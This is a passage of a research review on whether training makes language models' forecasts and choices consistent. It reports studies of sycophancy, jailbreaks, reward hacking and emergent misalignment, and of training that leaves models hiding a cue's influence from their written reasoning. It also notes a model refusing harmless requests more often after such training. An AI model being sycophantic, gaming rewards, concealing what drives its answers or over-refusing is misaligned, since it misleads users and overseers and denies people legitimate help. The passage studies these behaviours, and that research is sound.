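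Alternatively, the models may be accurately imitating human inconsistency. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this for religion and personal freedom, on which people disagree and the training text presumably contains contradictions. Their evidence is weak because it comes from four ladders. Imitation also doesn't easily explain why six of the seven open models favored the first portfolio and Gemma 4 the second, unless their training texts differed in some relevant way. None of the three 2026 studies gave people the same questions, which would test this explanation directly.

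If imitation explains a model's incoherence, the incoherence would persist because training rewarded it, not merely because training failed to penalize it. A model that learns to predict contradictory text lowers its loss by reproducing the contradictions, much as a model trained on majority votes can earn a perfect score by learning a cycle.

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" needs some way to choose between equally good options. This accounts for the choices between identical portfolios and probably for many of those between portfolios of equal estimated value. It doesn't explain why a table-like format changed Llama's attitude to risk, and it doesn't apply to the forecasts, where the models could give any probability to four decimal places.

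When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in a single question, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. The model could therefore forecast coherently when it saw the related events together, but it didn't do so reliably when asked about them separately.

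## Does training remove inconsistencies that it does not penalize?

Measurements of finished models can't show which part of training made their answers consistent or inconsistent. A more direct test is to measure a model's inconsistencies, train it on something that doesn't penalize them, and measure them again.

### Forecasters trained only for accuracy

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, provide such a comparison for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train it to forecast news events, such as who would become a country's prime minister by a certain date. The model gives its best guess and the probability q that the guess is right. Its reward is

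2 − (1 − q)² if the guess is right, and −q² if it is wrong

The reward combines a version of the Brier score with a bonus of 1 for a right guess. If the model states a probability of 0.3, a right guess gets a reward of 1.51 and a wrong one gets −0.09. For a guess with stated probability q and true probability p of being right, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating accurate probabilities. Without the bonus, the model avoided penalties about 40% of the time by answering "Unknown" with a stated probability near zero.

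The training set contained about 52,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions, for which the reward was the Brier score alone. The reward did not compare one answer with another.

The group then tested the model for consistency with ten checks from Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Each check puts logically related questions to the forecaster separately and tests whether the probabilities fit together. The violation score is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading with an automated market maker that starts from the forecaster's probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event the probability a and its negation the probability b, the score is

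−2 · log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

This is zero when a and b add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which is the threshold for failing a check. Near 50%, doubling the gap roughly quadruples the score. The table gives average violations before and after training:

| Check | What coherent forecasts satisfy | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A and a reworded A are equally likely | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
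| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
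| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A) | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Two conditionals | The same rule for three events | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| All ten | | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

A second score, which compares the forecasts with those of a forecaster who counts outcomes in repeated simulations, improved by only 4% overall. By that score, violations of the "or" check rose 28%. The paper's main text reports overall improvements of 44% on the first score and 19% on the second, but its detailed table supports only 15% and 4%.

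The strict version of the claim predicts no change. The test questions concern events up to 2028, so training couldn't have penalized wrong answers to them, yet nine kinds of violation became smaller and one became larger. Under the moderate version, the improvements could come from forecasting features that the training and test questions share, and more accurate probabilities limit how incoherent the forecasts can be. But the study didn't measure such features, so it doesn't test that explanation.

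The increase in inconsistency for negation counts against the view that training for accuracy produces coherence in general. The negation rule is a special case of the and/or rule. If B is "not A", then "A or B" is certain and "A and B" is impossible, so P(A) and P(B) must add to 1. A model that had learned the general rule should have improved on both checks.

A general shift up or down in the model's probabilities might explain both the improvements and the increase. If training halved every probability, an event at 40% and its paraphrase at 50% would drop to 20% and 25%, and the violation score would fall by about two-thirds. But another event at 60% and its negation at 40% would drop to 30% and 20%, which add up to 50% instead of 100%. The violation scores don't show the direction of the errors, so they can't confirm this explanation.

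A before-and-after comparison of one small model also can't show what training reliably does. The table gives no error margins, and another training run might improve on negation. The mix of training questions may matter too, since all ten checks use yes-or-no questions, which made up less than 4% of the final training set. In a separate experiment by Chandak and colleagues, training only on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions.

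Paleka and colleagues tried to make a model's forecasts more accurate by making them more consistent. Their system asked the model several related questions, then adjusted its answers so that a bettor couldn't profit from inconsistencies between them. This improved consistency on the checks that the system targeted, but not on the others, and the forecasts didn't become more accurate. The system didn't change the model's parameters, so the result isn't evidence about training.

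### Training against one irrelevant cue

Researchers can also penalize one inconsistency directly and see whether others disappear with it. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, did this for a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo multiple-choice questions and recorded its answers, half of them with written reasoning. They then added a remark in which the user suggested one of the options, and finetuned the model to give its original response anyway. The suggested option was random, so the model couldn't succeed by always avoiding it. The method needs no labels because the target is the model's own response, even when it is wrong.

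Chua and colleagues tested the finetuned model on other question sets, with the trained cue and eight new ones. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong option with the cue than without it. For two cues, "Are you sure?" and the order of two responses, they measured how often the answer changed. They also trained a control model further on its own answers to questions without cues.

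| Cue | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Solved example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black square that marked right answers in earlier examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
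| Examples in which good bets always paid off | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of two responses | 51% | 48% | 49% |

The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the effects of the eight untrained cues fell by an average of 37%. In the control, the effects of the untrained cues fell by 12%, so about a third of their improvement may have come from the extra finetuning alone. The rest of the improvement also contradicts the strict version of the claim.

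The order of responses was the clearest exception. The model judged which of two responses was better, then judged them again with their positions swapped. Consistency training helped no more than the control did, and Chua and colleagues suggest this was because there was no extra text for the model to learn to ignore. Of the nine cues, response order is the most similar to the portfolio choices that depended on position. An argument for a wrong option also kept most of its influence, perhaps because the model copied the faulty reasoning.

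How similar a cue looks to the trained one doesn't predict how far the improvement spreads. A planted answer resembles the trained cue, a suggested answer, since both put forward a particular option, but its effect fell by only about a quarter. The effect of the black square fell by more than half. Defenders of the moderate version could say afterwards that the square shared more features with the trained cue, but they couldn't have predicted this without measuring those features separately.

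Varied training examples helped. The main experiment used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and a negated version, placed at different points in the prompt. With a single wording, the average improvement on untrained cues was 20% instead of 37%.

### Later consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reduced sycophancy without lowering accuracy on ordinary questions. The paper also tested a new method that penalizes differences in the model's internal activity between the same question with and without the cue. Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts but changed the network differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training for matching answers made the internal activity on the two prompts less similar, while training for matching activity barely reduced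 the penalty on differing answers. Matching answers therefore aren't evidence that a network represents two prompts the same way.

The sycophancy tests used the same cue as the training, so they don't show whether the improvement spreads to other cues. A second set of tests used jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it), including some types that weren't in the training data. On one benchmark, consistency training lowered the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused harmless requests more often.

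A 2026 follow-up by Imran, Gupta and colleagues, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, had less success with untrained cues. They trained two open models to resist arguments for wrong options and tested them on five other cues. Chua and colleagues' method reduced the average effect of these untrained cues in Llama 3.1 (8B) but not in GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because a planted wrong answer influenced GPT-OSS-20B significantly more after training.

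The same training made both models less likely to mention a cue in their reasoning on questions where the cue still changed their answer. It penalized any difference from the original response, including a mention of the cue. This side effect makes the remaining inconsistencies harder to find by reading a model's reasoning.

Imran and colleagues therefore propose penalizing only a difference in how often the model gives the suggested answer. Let r be that rate with the cue and r₀ the rate without it. Each response to the prompt with the cue receives the reward

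−(r − r₀) · (T − r)

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. If the rates are 40% and 5%, a response that follows the suggestion gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. Mentioning the cue has no direct effect on the reward. The new method reduced the average effect of untrained cues in both models, and the models still mentioned those cues about as often as before, or more often. It was less effective than the older method against the trained cue, however, and GPT-OSS-20B became less likely to mention that one.

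### Penalties on incoherence itself

Cue-based training penalizes invariance failures one kind at a time. *Revealed Rationality* proposes penalties that would cover whole classes of incoherence, based on theorems about when a single objective could explain a set of choices. For probabilities, the penalty is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked that Andrews and Sarkar measured. For preferences, it uses a theorem by Afriat about spending. Suppose a model has $10 to spend in each of two questions:

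| | Apple | Pear | Model buys | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 |
| Question 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $8 |

In each question, the model could have bought the other basket and had $2 left. No objective under which more fruit is better can explain both choices. The conflict disappears if a basket counts as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, so the penalty is 0.2. Another theorem gives a penalty for investment choices that no single combination of probabilities and attitude to risk can explain. That penalty could detect a model that has coherent probabilities and coherent preferences but ignores the probabilities when it invests.

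However, simple questions of this kind may leave little to penalize. The proposal cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3.5 two-good budget problems in four areas. The average penalty would have been below 0.003 in each area. Problems with more goods might reveal more conflicts.

*Revealed Rationality* doesn't test its penalties in training, but a later preprint, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), tests a similar one for probabilities. It begins with a theorem on why ordinary language-model training can leave incoherence in place. Suppose that half of a model's training texts assert a claim and half deny it, and that 60% of the assertions but only 40% of the denials are in formal language. The best possible predictor of those texts gives the claim a probability of 60% in a formal context and 40% in an informal one. If it traded tickets that pay $1 if the claim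 is true at those probabilities, a bettor could sell it one for 60 cents in formal language, buy one for 40 cents in informal language, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind or a larger model wouldn't help, because the incoherent probabilities are already the best predictions of the texts, and training rewards them.

Dragonevskiy adds to training an opponent that bets against the model's probabilities for related claims, and penalizes the model by the opponent's guaranteed profit. Before this training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters allowed guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Training reduced the profit from bets on a claim and its negation about a hundredfold. In every run, the improvement also extended to a more complex logical pattern that training hadn't included, although the paper's theory predicted that coherence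 wouldn't spread to more complex patterns.

However, half of the runs ended with uninformative probabilities. A model that gives every claim and its negation 50% can't be exploited by negation bets, but it is useless as a forecaster. Adding a term for calibration (agreement between stated probabilities and how often claims are true) fixed this without lowering accuracy. In a comparison without the betting opponent, calibration alone reduced the profit on negation by a factor of about 2.4, so the penalty on incoherence was not responsible for all of the improvement on negation.

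In principle, becoming coherent shouldn't reduce accuracy. If a model gives a claim and its negation 60% each, its two squared errors total 0.52 whichever is true. Moving both to 50%, the nearest coherent pair, lowers the total to 0.50. But training won't necessarily find the nearest coherent pair. In a 7-billion-parameter model, incoherence fell almost to zero, but the model also became almost certain about most claims. Dragonevskiy attributes part of the apparent coherence to this overconfidence. These results come from a single-author preprint on small models, and according to its abstract, the transfer to 7 billion parameters was only partial.

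### Consistent models with bad aims

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 models they had finetuned to misbehave. The methods generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). But they usually made sycophancy worse. Only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method. The seven included Chua's and Irpan's methods, so those two methods' earlier success against sycophancy doesn't extend to every sycophantic model.

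The methods had little systematic effect on shortcuts. The test used models trained on restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with particular ratings, then reversed the relationship. A model that relies on the word can give similar answers every time, so a penalty on disagreement has little to correct.

Some of the seven methods generate several responses, select the one with the highest score, and train the model on it. Africa and Mani prove that this selection makes a bad behavior more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. If 40% of a model's responses are sycophantic, the highest-scoring of three is sycophantic 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³) when sycophantic responses always score highest, and 6% of the time (0.4³) when they always score lowest. But training on the models' own responses without selection explained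 much of the reduction in less stable misbehavior, and selection wasn't the main cause of the improvements.

Irpan and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by using only prompts that the model originally handled safely. They warn that consistency training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about a different kind of coherence, how well a model's answers predict one another. They prove that favoring answers that predict one another well gives the best guarantee of accuracy when the original model already approximates the source of the right answers well.

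### From synthetic questions to real decisions

It isn't known whether a model trained on artificial budget problems would become more consistent in real decisions. It could avoid the penalty through a shortcut, by learning to spend the same amount on every good, whatever the prices. With the $10 budgets above, it would buy 5 apples and 2.5 pears in the first question, and 2.5 apples and 5 pears in the second. Each basket would cost $12.50 at the other question's prices, so the choices don't conflict. The penalty would be zero for any number of such problems, but the rule wouldn't help the model choose between job offers or medical treatments.

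The existing evidence is indirect. *Revealed Rationality* cites Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), who finetuned a forecasting model on artificial choices that satisfied Afriat's condition and found that it predicted consumers' choices much better. But predicting other people's choices is a different task from making consistent ones. Imran and colleagues found smaller effects from consistency training than the original study did. They suspect this is because their test questions were much harder than their training questions, but they didn't check. If they are right, improvements on easy synthetic problems may shrink when decisions become difficult.

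### A test for general repair

Testing a model on new questions of a kind used in training can't distinguish a general improvement in consistency from many local ones. A better experiment would withhold entire kinds of inconsistency from training. For example, developers could penalize negation errors and answers swayed by users' suggestions, then test for preference cycles, position effects and the influence of an irrelevant third option. They would have to choose the withheld kinds before training and exclude examples of them from all the training data.

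The withheld kinds of consistency should also not follow logically from the trained ones. If training had made a model satisfy the and/or rule for every pair of events, including an event and its negation, success on negation would add no information. Some tests should involve realistic decisions whose format does not reveal that consistency is being measured.

A general repair should reduce every kind of inconsistency left out of the penalty, across repeated runs, and by more than the same amount of training without the penalty does. A wider set of local repairs would greatly reduce some kinds but leave others unchanged or even make them worse. The experimenters would also need to check that the model still responds to relevant differences, because a model that gives the same answer to every input can pass many consistency tests.

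The same experiment could test the moderate version. Before training, researchers would measure which internal features each kind of inconsistency depends on, then use the overlap to predict which kinds will shrink.

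## Does success at hard tasks require consistency in general?

According to an older argument, training in such an experiment would repair errors generally, provided that the tasks were hard enough. On this view, an agent can't succeed at long, difficult tasks while its choices work against one another. Training it to succeed would therefore also make its choices more consistent, even where no developer thought to penalize inconsistency.

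### Trades that lose an apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, made this argument in a 2021 exchange with the researcher Richard Ngo. The post *Agency and Coherence* quotes the passage and develops the idea. Yudkowsky describes an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. The agent has lost an apple and gained nothing. Yudkowsky argues that training the agent out of such trades makes its parts locally coherent, so that together they roughly follow a single utility function, although nothing in the agent enforces this overall. He compares this to a long piece of arithmetic, where the result is true if every step is valid, even though nobody checks each line against all the numbers there are.

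If an agent makes three trades in a week and its reward is the number of apples it has at the end, the three choices are scored together. The reward can then penalize a cycle of trades that loses apples, even if no single trade has a right answer. Long tasks therefore supply some of the penalty on incoherence that is missing when each choice is scored separately.

So far, though, this repairs only a penalized error. An agent that stops losing apples might still lose pears in a similar cycle. To argue for general coherence, defenders add that avoiding waste is a skill that generalizes because its instances have so much in common. A system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, since it has to learn almost the same things for both. The moderate version of the claim is compatible with this if the instances share internal features. The disagreement is about whether conflicts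 among preferences are similar enough for the skill to generalize in this way.

### How strong the pressure is

Money pumps and Dutch books show that an incoherent agent can lose money, but not that it will change. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes three ways such losses could lead to more coherent agents. The agent might revise its preferences, its makers or its training might select for less wasteful agents, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

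Grace was answering an objection by Rohin Shah, who pointed out that any behavior is coherent for an agent with suitable preferences. In one of her examples, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant might want this sequence, perhaps because it likes agreeing to offers. But if it wants a good membership and low costs, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is losing something it wants. Grace argues that this creates pressure to change, whether or not an observer could find a goal that fits the behavior.

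AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to reform its conflicting preferences. The agent must be able to detect the conflict and change its preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, and the agent must want to avoid that loss. The page concludes that the pressure to reform may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Training can change the preferences without the agent having to detect the conflict itself, but only if the conflict causes losses during training.

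Grace argues that the pressure toward coherence is weak, since people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Her example is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people choose in a way that no expected-utility maximizer would. She adds that the human case is an uncertain guide to AI, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took evolution and culture much longer.

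The pressure to be consistent also depends on whether rivals are present. *Agency and Coherence* points out that most machine-learning models train alone, so they run into their own inconsistencies only by chance, whereas coherent rivals would look for them. Suppose a losing cycle comes up in one of every 10,000 training episodes and loses the model one apple. The average penalty is then 0.0001 apples per episode. A rival who could steer every episode into the cycle would make the penalty 10,000 times as large. The post predicts that even the weaker pressure will add up with enough training, but doesn't estimate how much training that would take.

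Coherence can also slow an agent down. A comment on the post compares an agent that never takes an incoherent step with one that works 1% faster but takes incoherent steps 1% of the time. If a single incoherent step is enough to lose, the faster agent still wins most races of up to 68 steps, because 0.99^68 is just over 50%. Over 500 steps, it would win fewer than 1% of them. Selection for success might therefore allow incoherence in short tasks but strongly disfavor it in long ones.

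### Heuristics and tasks

Some critics doubt that capability and coherence go together. People who want to achieve more tend to earn money, take courses and befriend the powerful, while those who want to become less conflicted tend to do other things, such as reflecting on what they have wanted over the years. The first kind of activity mostly requires knowledge of the world and the second knowledge of oneself, so an agent with limited time has to trade one off against the other. The comparison fits a model in training less well, because the model doesn't decide how to spend its time. Gradient descent makes whatever changes lower the loss, and some of those might remove conflicts.

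A related objection, made by DragonGod (2023) in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, is that animals and learned systems carry out computations that correlated with good performance in the past, rather than maximizing one fixed utility function. On this view, different situations activate different computations. DragonGod calls this low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on which training objectives select for coherence.

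Llama3-8B fits this description because it does arithmetic by combining many neurons that respond to narrow patterns. But it got most of the problems right, so a bundle of heuristics can give mostly consistent answers where training rewards consistency. One reply to DragonGod similarly suggests that the parts of an agent may stop interfering with one another without the agent adopting a single overall objective.

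Defenders can also grant that minds are bundles of heuristics and still argue that tasks themselves require coherence. Building a working product over several months, for example, takes many actions in different fields. Any process that finishes the job must keep those actions aimed at the same result, whatever it is made of.

This is the most persuasive form of the argument, but it applies only to the process that carries out the task. For a language model, that process is one run of the model with its instructions, tools and notes. The same parameters could pursue one goal steadily for a month in one run and an incompatible goal in another, and both runs might succeed.

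Skills can also grow faster than the connections between them. A commenter on one of the critiques of *The Hot Mess of AI*, the study discussed next, gives the example of someone who learns a theorem superficially. They can solve the textbook's problems but can't prove the theorem or recognize other uses for it, so they have become more capable and less integrated. The commenter proposes the term "absolute coherence" for the ability to combine many things, and "relative coherence" for how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could. Ten skills form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so an agent that keeps learning skills could resolve more conflicts between them every year while the share it has resolved falls.

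### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a related question: when a model fails, does it fail the same way each time? They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance, added up over all questions:

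error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors)

Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead gave one trained model the same question repeatedly, usually at least 30 times.

The squared-error version of the measure is the easiest to calculate. It represents each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other, and the error is the average squared distance from the right list. If A is the right answer to a question, three models might score as follows:

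| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The best model has the highest error-incoherence, which in this example equals 100% minus the error rate. The measure is still meaningful, because the third model's rare errors are departures from its usual answer, but a high value doesn't mean the model is poor. The paper's main results use a version based on log probabilities, and the squared-error version gave similar patterns.

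### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all using reasoning. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), the MMLU exam, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model's reasoning was longer on average, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one.

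That comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes more variable errors. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the options than a short one can. The pattern would then reflect the questions, not a weakness of the models. A model may also reason longer in attempts where it happens to be undecided, and the indecision would then cause both the length and the variation.

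When the researchers increased reasoning themselves, by giving models larger reasoning budgets, the pattern did not reappear. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This isn't a clean test either, because the companies don't publish how these budgets work, but it counts against the idea that more reasoning always makes errors less consistent. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes.

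Averaging several answers from o4-mini on GPQA also helped. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the third model in the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 90% to 50%. An agent can't average over nine attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file, so long real-world tasks need another form of correction.

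### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model in their study (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Error-incoherence fell with scale on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

Variance's share of the error increased most clearly in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the transformers got larger. They interpret this to mean that the transformers learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

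RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the small transformers' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a wrong objective, so the result doesn't show how a capable system with a bad goal would behave. RobertM also argues that the “Hot Mess” paper emphasizes its results selectively, since in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For the Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

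The two sides also disagree about whether coherence is hard to train. Hägele and colleagues argue that almost no dynamical systems act as optimizers of a fixed loss, so nobody should expect AI to become one without considerable effort. RobertM counters with a response from Claude Opus 4.5 that almost no dynamical systems produce grammatical English either, yet language models do. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so a property's rarity is weak evidence of how hard it is to train. Developers are also putting effort into coherence when they train models to finish long tasks.

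### Why error-incoherence is not incoherence of preferences

A model can have a preference cycle without any error-incoherence. Suppose the right ranking is A, B, C, and a model always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its only error is picking C over A, which it does every time, so all of its error is bias. Another model might pick the right option in each pair 90% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 90%, but its usual choices follow a single ranking.

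The measure also requires a right answer, because bias is the distance from that answer, and many preferences have no right answer. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could measure only how much the content of the responses varied.

RobertM mainly objects that the paper switches between this technical quantity and the everyday meaning of "incoherent". By the technical measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent, while a powerful system with tiny errors, nearly all from variance, would be highly incoherent. That high incoherence score would be no reassurance about the system's goals. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

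A member of the research team, replying to RobertM, agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". Its evidence bears only indirectly on the argument about hard tasks. It shows that models can become more accurate while a larger share of their remaining errors varies between attempts, but it doesn't show whether the models' preferences conflict.

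### What long tasks reward

Whether training on long tasks produces consistency depends on where the conflict lies. Take an agent that earns a reward whenever it completes a task:

| Where the conflict lies | Example | Does the reward penalize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Within one attempt | The agent renames a function in one file but uses the old name in another | Yes, if the program then fails |
| Between attempts at one task | The agent repairs a program on Monday but fails on Tuesday | Yes, through the failed attempt |
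| Between wordings of one request | The agent repairs the program only when the request is polite | Only if training includes the wording that fails |
| Between tasks | The agent invests cautiously in one task and gambles in another with the same instructions | Not if both attempts earn the reward |

Models have become much better at avoiding the first kind of conflict, or at recovering from it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Recent models have much longer time horizons than earlier ones.

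Suppose the risk of a fatal mistake is the same for every minute of a task. A horizon of one hour then corresponds to a risk of about 1.1% per minute, and a horizon of ten hours to about a tenth of that. Some of the improvement must come from greater knowledge and skill. But models that regularly undid their own work could hardly have reached longer horizons, so the trend supports the claim that tasks require coherence within a run.

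Longer horizons don't conflict with the finding that errors vary more in longer attempts, because the horizon measures how often a model succeeds, while error-incoherence measures how much its failures differ from one another. In the table of three models, the most successful one, which is right 90% of the time, is also the most "incoherent".

METR's measurements don't show whether a model's choices in one task fit its choices in another, because each task counts as a separate success or failure. Longer tasks could reveal more of these conflicts, because a single reward would depend on more choices. If an agent manages a portfolio for a year and its reward depends on the final balance, March trades that conflict with September trades can lower the reward. If each day were a separate task, the same trades might never be compared.

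Conflicts between tasks that training does not penalize would disappear only if coherence learned within tasks carried over. The evidence that it does is mixed. Training for accurate forecasts reduced most kinds of inconsistency but increased one. In the experiment with ladders of outcomes, reasoning helped most models, but scale had no steady effect. Neither experiment tested Yudkowsky's argument directly, which would require training a model on long tasks and then measuring its preferences elsewhere.

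Such a test should include close choices, like those between portfolios that depended on the order of the options. An agent could keep choosing by position and lose very little on any task, but a rival who learned of this habit could control those choices by reordering the options. A reward for completing tasks would penalize the habit only if the training tasks included such a rival, or if the small losses added up to a failure.
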